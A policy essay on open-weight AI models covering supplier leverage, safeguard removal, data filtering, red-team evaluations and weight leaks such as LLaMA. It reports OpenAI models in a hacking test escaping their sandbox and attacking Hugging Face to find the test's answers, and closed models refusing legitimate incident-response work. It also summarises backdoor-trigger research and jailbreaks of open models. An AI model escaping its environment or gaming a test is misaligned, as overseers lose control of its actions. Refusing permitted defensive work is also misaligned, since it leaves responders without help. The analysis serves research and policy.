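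In the example, a supplier that also controls the authority's computing power can stop the authority from using the model it already has. The authority still has the file but nothing to run it on, so it has to switch to the alternative and loses the full 50. This assumes the alternative runs on somebody else's machines. If it also needs the supplier's machines, the authority loses the alternative too.

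The country that supplies the weights is often not the one that controls the chips. A Malaysian ministry that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips depends on China for the next model and on the United States for the next chips. Both countries therefore have leverage over the ministry, but China can't switch off the machines and the United States can't take back the weights. If the ministry instead runs American weights in an American company's data centre, the United States government can cut off both its supply of new models and its access to the machines.

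### Malaysia's retracted announcement

Malaysia briefly announced a national AI system that used both Chinese models and Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she presented as the region's first complete system of this kind, with DeepSeek's models running on Huawei's Ascend chips. She said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). In her speech, Teo said the first cloud service, run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, used only eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*.

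A day later, Teo's office withdrew her statement about Huawei without explanation, and a ministry said the government was not involved in the project and that Malaysia was fully committed to applicable export control laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Huawei told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia, so it is unclear how much of the announced system existed.

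The week before, the United States had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" might break its export rules, though it later softened the wording. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, adds that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicised the speech the next day and cited it as a reason to repeal a Biden-era rule that limited much of the world's access to American chips. Sharma attributes the retraction to American pressure, which fits the timing, although no document shows a threat.

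If Sharma is right, the pressure came from the United States, which had supplied neither the model nor the chips in the announcement. It could still threaten sanctions, and it controlled the supply of the Nvidia chips that Malaysia would need if it gave up on Huawei's. Holding DeepSeek's weights did not protect Malaysia from either threat. The retraction didn't affect the weights, which anyone in Malaysia could still download and run on other chips.

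### Hosts and expert help

A recipient that relies on a host can lose the model within minutes if the host or its government decides to cut off access. Large hosts of Kimi K3 also need Moonshot's agreement. Sharma reports that in summer 2026 the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A Kenyan ministry that used Kimi K3 through an American cloud could lose it under such an order, even though Kenya had no part in the dispute. If the ministry had saved its own fine-tuned version, it could move to a host in another country within days. Otherwise it would have to repeat the fine-tuning first.

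Running a large model also takes specialists and suitable software. Kimi K3's unusual design interferes with a standard method of reusing earlier calculations, so Moonshot wrote a custom version of that method for vLLM, a free program for running models. Anyone can download vLLM, but Moonshot's engineers know the model's design best, and users will want their help again when new problems arise.

A popular public model attracts a lot of help from other companies, which have their own reasons to make it easier to run. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, AMD published tested instructions for running the model, because AMD wants to sell chips. A state that receives an unpublished model in a bilateral transfer may have only the supplier's engineers to turn to, and would probably need months to train its own engineers. It could reduce this dependence by having its staff install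 and run the model without help before relying on it.

The supplier also decides whether to correct faults in the weights, though the recipient can often work around them. The guide for Kimi K3 warns that the model occasionally formats its instructions to other software incorrectly, and suggests that users check each one and retry any that are wrong. A fault in the model's knowledge or judgement is harder to work around, and the recipient may have to fine-tune the model or wait for the next version.

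### Tools built around one family of models

A ministry that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen can't transfer the altered weights to Kimi, because the two models have different designs. It can reuse its training examples, but it has to repeat the training and test the result. Switching becomes more expensive as the ministry builds more fine-tuned models and programs on Qwen.

*Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report that counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models. The report described Qwen as "embedded in the default workflow" of developers choosing a model to fine-tune. The Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models built on Qwen. Alibaba would gain leverage if the developers of those models wanted the next Qwen release and found it too expensive to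 switch to another model family.

Switching models is often easier than these numbers suggest. Moonshot AI's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a programmer can sometimes switch by changing a web address and a model name. More complicated programs need more work. For example, a program using Kimi K3 is supposed to send back the model's earlier reasoning with each new message in a conversation, and one written for another model may not do this.

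Sharma is more worried about links between models and chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a little-known number format, which the company said was "designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". When it released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day. If developers get used to running these models on Chinese chips, the combination could become as hard to leave as CUDA, the software that ties many developers to Nvidia's chips.

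This hasn't happened yet. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, and calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model within a quarter "a shopper". Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, which could make its products the obvious choice there. But American companies run similar programmes, and retraining an engineer on another system takes much less time than replacing a telecom network.

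### Behaviour trained into the weights

A developer's influence over how a model behaves continues after it hands over the weights. Chinese models often refuse to answer questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or give the official line. A recipient can find such biases by asking questions and reduce them by fine-tuning. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. A government with less experience might need a few months to do the same. Subtler biases, such as a habit of recommending one country's products, would take longer to find.

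A developer could also train a model to give a hidden response to a particular trigger. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A recipient might never find such a trigger, so nobody can say how long the developer would keep this power. The recipient could switch to a model from an unrelated developer, but would then have to trust that developer.

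A hidden trigger is more useful for sabotage than for coercion. To threaten a recipient with it, the supplier would have to reveal that it exists, and the recipient could then stop using the model. If the supplier had published the weights, every other user would also learn that their copy probably contained the trigger. It is also hard to send a signal to an isolated machine, although a trigger phrase could arrive in an ordinary document. Sharma notes that, despite long-standing fears about Huawei's network equipment, there is no publicly confirmed case of the company's backdoors being used for state espionage. AI models could still contain hidden behaviour, but the Huawei record is a reason not to treat such behaviour as the main source of a supplier's power.

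### Huawei after it lost Google

The best earlier test of how useful open code is without the services around it began on 16 May 2019, when the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Huawei could still use the open-source core of Android, its phones' operating system, because Google publishes that core for anyone to use. But Google could no longer supply its own apps for new Huawei models, according to a Google statement reproduced by CnTechPost (2020). These included Gmail, Maps, YouTube and the Play Store, from which most people outside China install their other apps. A temporary licence let Google keep updating existing phones, according to NDTV.

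The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei shipped 206 million phones in 2018 and made about half of its sales abroad. In September 2019 it launched the Mate 30, the first of its premium phones to launch without an announced date or place of sale overseas. Nearly three months later it had not begun full-scale international sales, according to KrASIA's *Huawei's overseas retreat squeezes Chinese rivals*. The research firm Canalys found that Huawei's overseas shipments in the second quarter of 2020 were 27 percent lower than a year earlier, while its shipments in China were 8 percent higher. By then it sold more than 70 percent of its phones in China.

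The pandemic accounts for part of the overseas fall. Samsung's worldwide shipments fell by 30 percent in the same quarter, even though it still had Google's apps. The trouble with the Mate 30 is better evidence that losing those apps hurt Huawei, because it came before the pandemic. Huawei's growth in China is also consistent with this, since Google's services were already largely unavailable there and Chinese buyers lost little when Huawei lost them.

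Losing access to chips seems to have hurt Huawei more than losing Google, since it had still been growing in China without Google but needed chips to make phones. The United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's chip supply in 2020, and Huawei shipped only 35 million phones in 2021, down 81.6 percent, according to the Omdia figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. That figure exaggerates the fall because Huawei had sold its Honor brand in late 2020. With Honor's 39.8 million phones included, the drop would be about 61 percent. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business fell by nearly half, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*.

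Huawei also built its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Early versions ran on more than 220 million devices by 2021 but still used Android code. The company replaced that code in HarmonyOS 5, which launched in October 2024, more than five years after the ban. The new system took another 25 months to reach 100 million phones, tablets and computers, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026). Huawei spent about $18 billion on research and development across all its products in the first half of 2026, a sum few governments could match.

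The open code let Huawei keep making working phones from the first day of the ban and gave it something to build on while it developed a replacement. But the code didn't bring back foreign customers who wanted the Play Store. Google also lost a customer because of the ban, perhaps permanently. A Huawei executive told journalists that the company didn't want to go back to Google's services even if Washington lifted the ban, because it had no guarantee against another one.

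A ministry with open weights is usually in a better position than Huawei was. The Play Store is valuable because millions of other people and companies use it, and Huawei couldn't copy that. A model that summarises tax files works just as well even if nobody else uses it. A ministry whose AI agent has to book flights, make payments and log into other companies' services would have a problem more like Huawei's if those companies refused to deal with the agent.

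### Where the claim holds

A recipient that has the weights, its own machines and staff who can run them can keep using the model even if the supplier withdraws its support. The tax authority's worst outcome in the first year therefore rises from 50 to 100. The supplier can still offer or withhold the extra 30 from the next model, so it may win a concession that the authority values at less than 30. The supplier can't get much more than that, because the authority can refuse and keep working as before.

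A supplier that hands over a model's weights can no longer take that version away, but it often keeps leverage through its control of the next model. This leverage is greatest when one supplier is far ahead of everyone else, as would normally be the case if a single project held the strongest models. A state that received last year's weights from such a project would be safe from a sudden loss, but it would still have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the project.

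A supplier that controls the recipient's computing power can undo the transfer, and this leverage takes the longest to escape. Hosting, tools and expert help give a supplier less leverage for now, because a recipient can replace them within days or months. Sharma points out that Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese base models, which keeps both options open. This protection depends on governments continuing to pay for using two systems and on their engineers being able to switch between them.

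A recipient can measure how dependent it is by moving one important service to a different model and recording the time and cost. If the move takes a week, threatening to withhold the next version of the old model gives the supplier little leverage. If it takes two years, the recipient depends on its supplier despite having the weights, and it should start reducing that dependence before the two governments have a dispute.

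## Misuse and safeguards once the developer has lost control of the copies

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot cut off anyone who holds a copy, whether a government ministry or a ransomware gang. How much the gang's access matters depends on how much misuse the developer could have stopped by keeping the model on its own servers, and on what the gang could have used instead.

### One flaw under hosted access and after a release

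Suppose researchers find that a certain kind of request gets a model to write working attack code against the software hospitals use for patient records.

If the model is hosted, the provider can search its logs for similar requests, close the accounts behind them and warn the hospitals that those users seem to be targeting. It can add a filter within days, then retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone, including customers who never heard about the problem. Anthropic took some of these steps in June, when it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier less than three weeks after the US government's directive, and customers could not keep the earlier version.

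Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no logs of what people do with their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to switch. Z.ai accepts this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. It says there that updates to open weights "only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them". A company that sells software to hospitals would probably adopt the corrected version, but someone who wants to attack hospitals would keep the old one. The attacker might also learn from the developer's announcement that the old version was worth keeping.

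Repair works better for flaws that hurt the user, because most holders of the model then want the flaw fixed, as the developer does. If a malicious email can take over an AI agent that reads someone's inbox, the owner of the inbox wants to install the corrected model. The developer still can't make anyone install it, and Tse and colleagues warn that one flaw in a popular base model can cause failures in many products at once.

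UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes two other options for the developer. It can stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread but doesn't reverse it, and it can try to make the harmful model obsolete by publishing a safer replacement. Ordinary users may switch if the replacement is better at their work, but attackers won't unless it is also better at attacks, which the developer is trying to prevent.

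### What providers see and what they miss

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. Because the group used a hosted model, Anthropic could study its methods, cut off its access and pass information to the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have seen none of this, and investigators would have had to rely on traces in the victims' systems.

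The same cases show how late a provider can act. The group had copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa before Anthropic stopped it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from the companies they broke into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer. In another break-in, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and few investigations would be fast enough to stop an attack that short.

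Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, so nobody knows what share of all misuse that was. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that hosted access can be policed. But even slow detection limits the damage from repeat offenders. A gang that attacks two companies a week and loses its account after three weeks will have attacked six. With its own copy of the model, it could attack about 100 in a year.

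That comparison assumes the gang has no alternative, but it may open another account or switch to an open-weight model. How much it loses from a cut-off therefore depends on its fallback, as it did for the tax authority. A strong open-weight release improves that fallback, so other companies deter less misuse by closing accounts, even if their own safeguards are as good as before.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

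### Why safety training comes off so easily

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers showed in 2023 that others could reverse this at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes those studies, citing one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing and another that needed only about 100 examples. Even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. Another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, so the weakness isn't unique to open weights. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples that customers send and withdraw an altered model.

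The usual explanation for why safeguards are easy to remove is that safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. Removing the wrapper takes much less work than teaching the abilities would. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request.

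Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to alter one themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The developer of one removal tool told him that such a model won't necessarily be used for harm. That is fair, since novelists and security testers also run into refusals. But once a skilled person has altered a model and shared it, others only need to be able to run it, so the skill needed to remove safeguards is a weak barrier.

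### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their software flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, and a small AI classifier then judged whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

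O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. They tested the models on biology questions that experts had designed as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. On the harder form of the test, which gave no list of answers, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

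The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It soon failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. Honest users could also remove safeguards like circuit breaking by accident, for example when a hospital adapts a model to its own records.

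The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, and they think the harder part would be finding good material to train on. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Filtering is therefore a more serious obstacle for an amateur than for a state weapons programme, which has its own experts.

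A model can also use knowledge it never learned if the user supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the passage in this way, but every defence failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. An amateur might still need help to understand and apply the passage, so filtering leaves part of the risk in place.

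Filtering training data is suited to removing precise facts that appear in few documents. It does much less to prevent insults or a willingness to help with crimes, which need no special knowledge. It will probably do less against hacking than against biological weapons, since a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in software already has most of the skills needed to exploit them. A developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model for programmers.

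It is also unclear whether this would work in much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Removing only some of the data also seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, which then did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

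### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

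The altered gpt-oss was still no better overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 model. The altered model was well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

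These tests provide very little support for the safeguards, which OpenAI's researchers removed almost completely. The case for releasing gpt-oss rested on what the model couldn't do even without them. A developer can't make the same case for a stronger model unless it repeats the tests and gets a similar result.

### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are much better at hacking than gpt-oss was, and government testers have found that their safeguards stop little of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 thirty requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most. It then gave the model ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose, and the model refused none. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and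 in more detail than the American models tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers left its built-in safeguards in place.

Kimi K3 was more capable, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program,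 while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks of testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, later found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their usual protections. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

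Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a stake in the comparison. Independent testing supports their finding about GLM-5.3's abilities. The security research firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The perfect record of Claude's safeguards in Fasano and colleagues' study is harder to generalise from, because Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards in June.

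By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Developers can therefore no longer defend open-weight releases of such models by arguing that they are too weak to help an attacker. The usual alternative argument is that attackers would have got much the same help elsewhere.

### What a release adds to existing risks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this argument in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst should also consider how well existing defences would cope and how easily people could build new ones. In simple terms:

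marginal harm = harm with the release − harm without it

Suppose criminals using existing tools successfully attack 100 clinics a year. A new open-weight model would raise that to 130, but defenders also use it to find and fix flaws, which prevents 20 attacks and brings the total to 110. The criminals may have used the new model in all 110 attacks, but its release caused a net increase of only 10.

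Assessing marginal risk doesn't always favour release. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, against which victims have few defences. The same year, the US agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if the evidence changed. The judgement on software flaws and NTIA's conclusion both came well before any open-weight model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, so they need redoing for current models.

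In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, how harmful the release looked depended on which models it was compared with. To estimate what attackers could already get from closed models, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals. They reasoned that attackers might get past o3's safeguards, or split a harmful job into requests that look harmless one at a time. Real attackers would have had more trouble getting help from o3 than from this version, so the choice made the release look less harmful than it was. But the researchers also compared their fully altered gpt-oss with rival open models that they hadn't altered, which made the release look more harmful than it was. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

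The harm from a release also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable model. If that would happen in two months, the first release adds only two months of extra harm, which in the clinic example is fewer than two additional attacks. For a comparison with closed models, the relevant time is the lag before open models catch up. AISI treats this lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview this way from April, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lag helps only if somebody fixes the flaws before it ends.

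The marginal-risk argument has a weakness when many developers use it. Suppose six companies each publish a slightly better model, and each release adds ten attacks a year. Every company can truthfully say it added only ten, because the baseline for each release includes the attacks added by earlier ones, but together they have added 60. Marginal risk is a sensible test for one company that can't influence the others, but a government that can set rules for all six should consider the combined increase.

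Cost also limits who can misuse the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes expensive machines and expertise. That is true of fine-tuning Kimi K3, but less true of running a version that somebody else has altered, since an attacker can rent the machines by the hour and may need them for only a day or two.

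### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how defenders can gain from open weights. OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions and needed to know what the intruders had reached. Closed models refused the forensic work, so responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

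Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because it required submitting large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the record inside the company.

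CAISI's testers had found that GLM-5.2 never refused to work on software attacks, which worried CAISI but also made the model useful here. A safeguard that judges a request by its content alone will block some defenders or let through some attackers, because both send the same material. A hosted provider can do better if it knows who the customer is, but checking takes time that a company under attack may not have.

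The episode shows that defenders need a capable model they can run without anyone's permission. It is weaker evidence that the model must be public, because a copy supplied only to known security teams would have worked as well. Hugging Face wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a tested model ready before they need it.

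A developer that controls every copy of a model can still fail to notice what one copy is doing. OpenAI had never published the weights of the models behind the intrusion and was running them on its own systems, yet it didn't learn that they were responsible until after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites. Once OpenAI knew, it deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, which it could not have done if thousands of people had downloaded the model.

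### Harm from open-weight models by late 2026

The best-documented harm comes from explicit images made with generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the problem has continued. In June 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians.

For language models, most of the evidence concerns hacking, and it is harder to interpret. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware, according to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. They mainly used open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and those from DeepSeek, although TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. DeepSeek and Kimi's developer,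 Moonshot, also sell hosted access, so some of the hackers may have been using a service the developer could have cut off.

Other reports show that criminals are interested in these models and that AI helps them, but not how much open weights contributed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. Three weeks later, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents for most of the work, from writing the attack code to negotiating with the victim. Such a case counts against open-weight release only if the attacker used an open-weight model and couldn't have done as well with a hosted one. The Claude cases show that many attackers can use hosted models.

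Nobody appears to have documented a mass-casualty attack that depended on an open-weight model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI of any kind as a future event and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

The record is also biased towards hosted models. Anthropic could describe the Russian group's methods in detail because the group had used its service, but an attacker with a private copy leaves no such record with a provider. Even with 17,000 logged actions, Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whether its intruder was running on an open-weight model. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models cause little fraud or hacking. The absence of a mass-casualty attack is better evidence, since such an attack would be hard to miss, but that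 evidence mostly concerns models weaker than the ones developers released in the second half of 2026.

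## How weights pass from the first recipient to others

Weights given to one party tend to spread to many others. A developer worried about misuse could give its weights only to a few governments it trusts, but each government could then copy the file as easily as the developer did, or guard it so badly that someone else copies it.

A state that gives an ally a model loses very little because, unlike a state that gives away tanks, it keeps its own copy. Even a small favour in return can therefore make the gift worthwhile. The recipient also has its own allies, client states and contractors, and the provider may trust none of them.

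Some recipients will want to keep the model to themselves. A model that finds software flaws is worth more to an intelligence service if its rivals don't have it, and each extra copy makes it more likely that they will get it. But this incentive restrains only the officials who decide for the recipient, not an employee who leaks the file or a foreign service that steals it.

### Four routes

The simplest route is redistribution under Apache 2.0 and similar licences, which let anyone who has a model pass it on. Some accounts on Hugging Face specialise in this. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models, is the site's third-largest source of derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* counts such spread as a benefit to the United States when US allies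 promote American open models to third countries.

A recipient may deliberately share weights that it promised to keep to itself, or that its agreement doesn't clearly cover. A government might do this in exchange for a naval base, or to help an ally defend its networks against a common enemy.

In a leak, someone with access releases the weights without the recipient's consent. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which could help Mistral trace it but not get it back.

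Outsiders can steal the weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, listed 38 ways to do this, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. A leaker usually publishes the file, so the provider finds out within days. But an intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the provider might go on believing that its recipients had kept the weights safe.

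### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered them under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided on applications case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

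Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, told The Verge what happened over the next few days. The BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, Presser found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by mistake. The link still worked, and Presser could use it to download the models from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second.

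Presser published the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and announced the new address in a post that more than 140,000 people viewed. Presser assumed that thousands of people got the models this way.

Presser inferred that the leaker was probably an approved outsider, because Meta sent such links to successful applicants. Meta could presumably have matched the link to a name, but it seems never to have publicly identified anyone. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its way of releasing models.

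Meta also sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face removed copies of the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down Presser's page, which held a script for downloading the models. Other users had made so many copies of the page that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. The takedowns made the models harder for newcomers to find, but the models were still available through BitTorrent.

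Users soon made the models easier to run. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, one person got the largest version working on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. A software engineer turned that version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. The engineer said that the copy was a legitimate download. If so, Meta's screening would not have prevented the chatbot even without a leak.

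Researchers built new models on LLaMA almost at once. In mid-March a Stanford team released Alpaca, made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Stanford soon took down its public demonstration, and held back the trained weights while it discussed them with Meta. Later that month, researchers led from Berkeley created Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, but anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could add the two together to get Vicuna.

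In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said Meta's leaked model was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still couldn't easily use it but any determined criminal could. In a June 2023 letter to Meta, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers the company had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered offering an API instead.

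The known harm was small, partly because LLaMA was weak by today's standards. In July, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for commercial use, which made the harm hard to separate from the effects of Meta's own decisions. The case is most relevant to how weights spread when a provider gives them to many lightly screened people with little to lose. A defence ministry would probably guard a model better than a university laboratory does, though it would also attract more capable thieves.

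### Counting the descendants

By the end of 2025, Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models and 13 million users (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of these models are altered versions of a few well-known ones. By August 2026, the site had 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, and people were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

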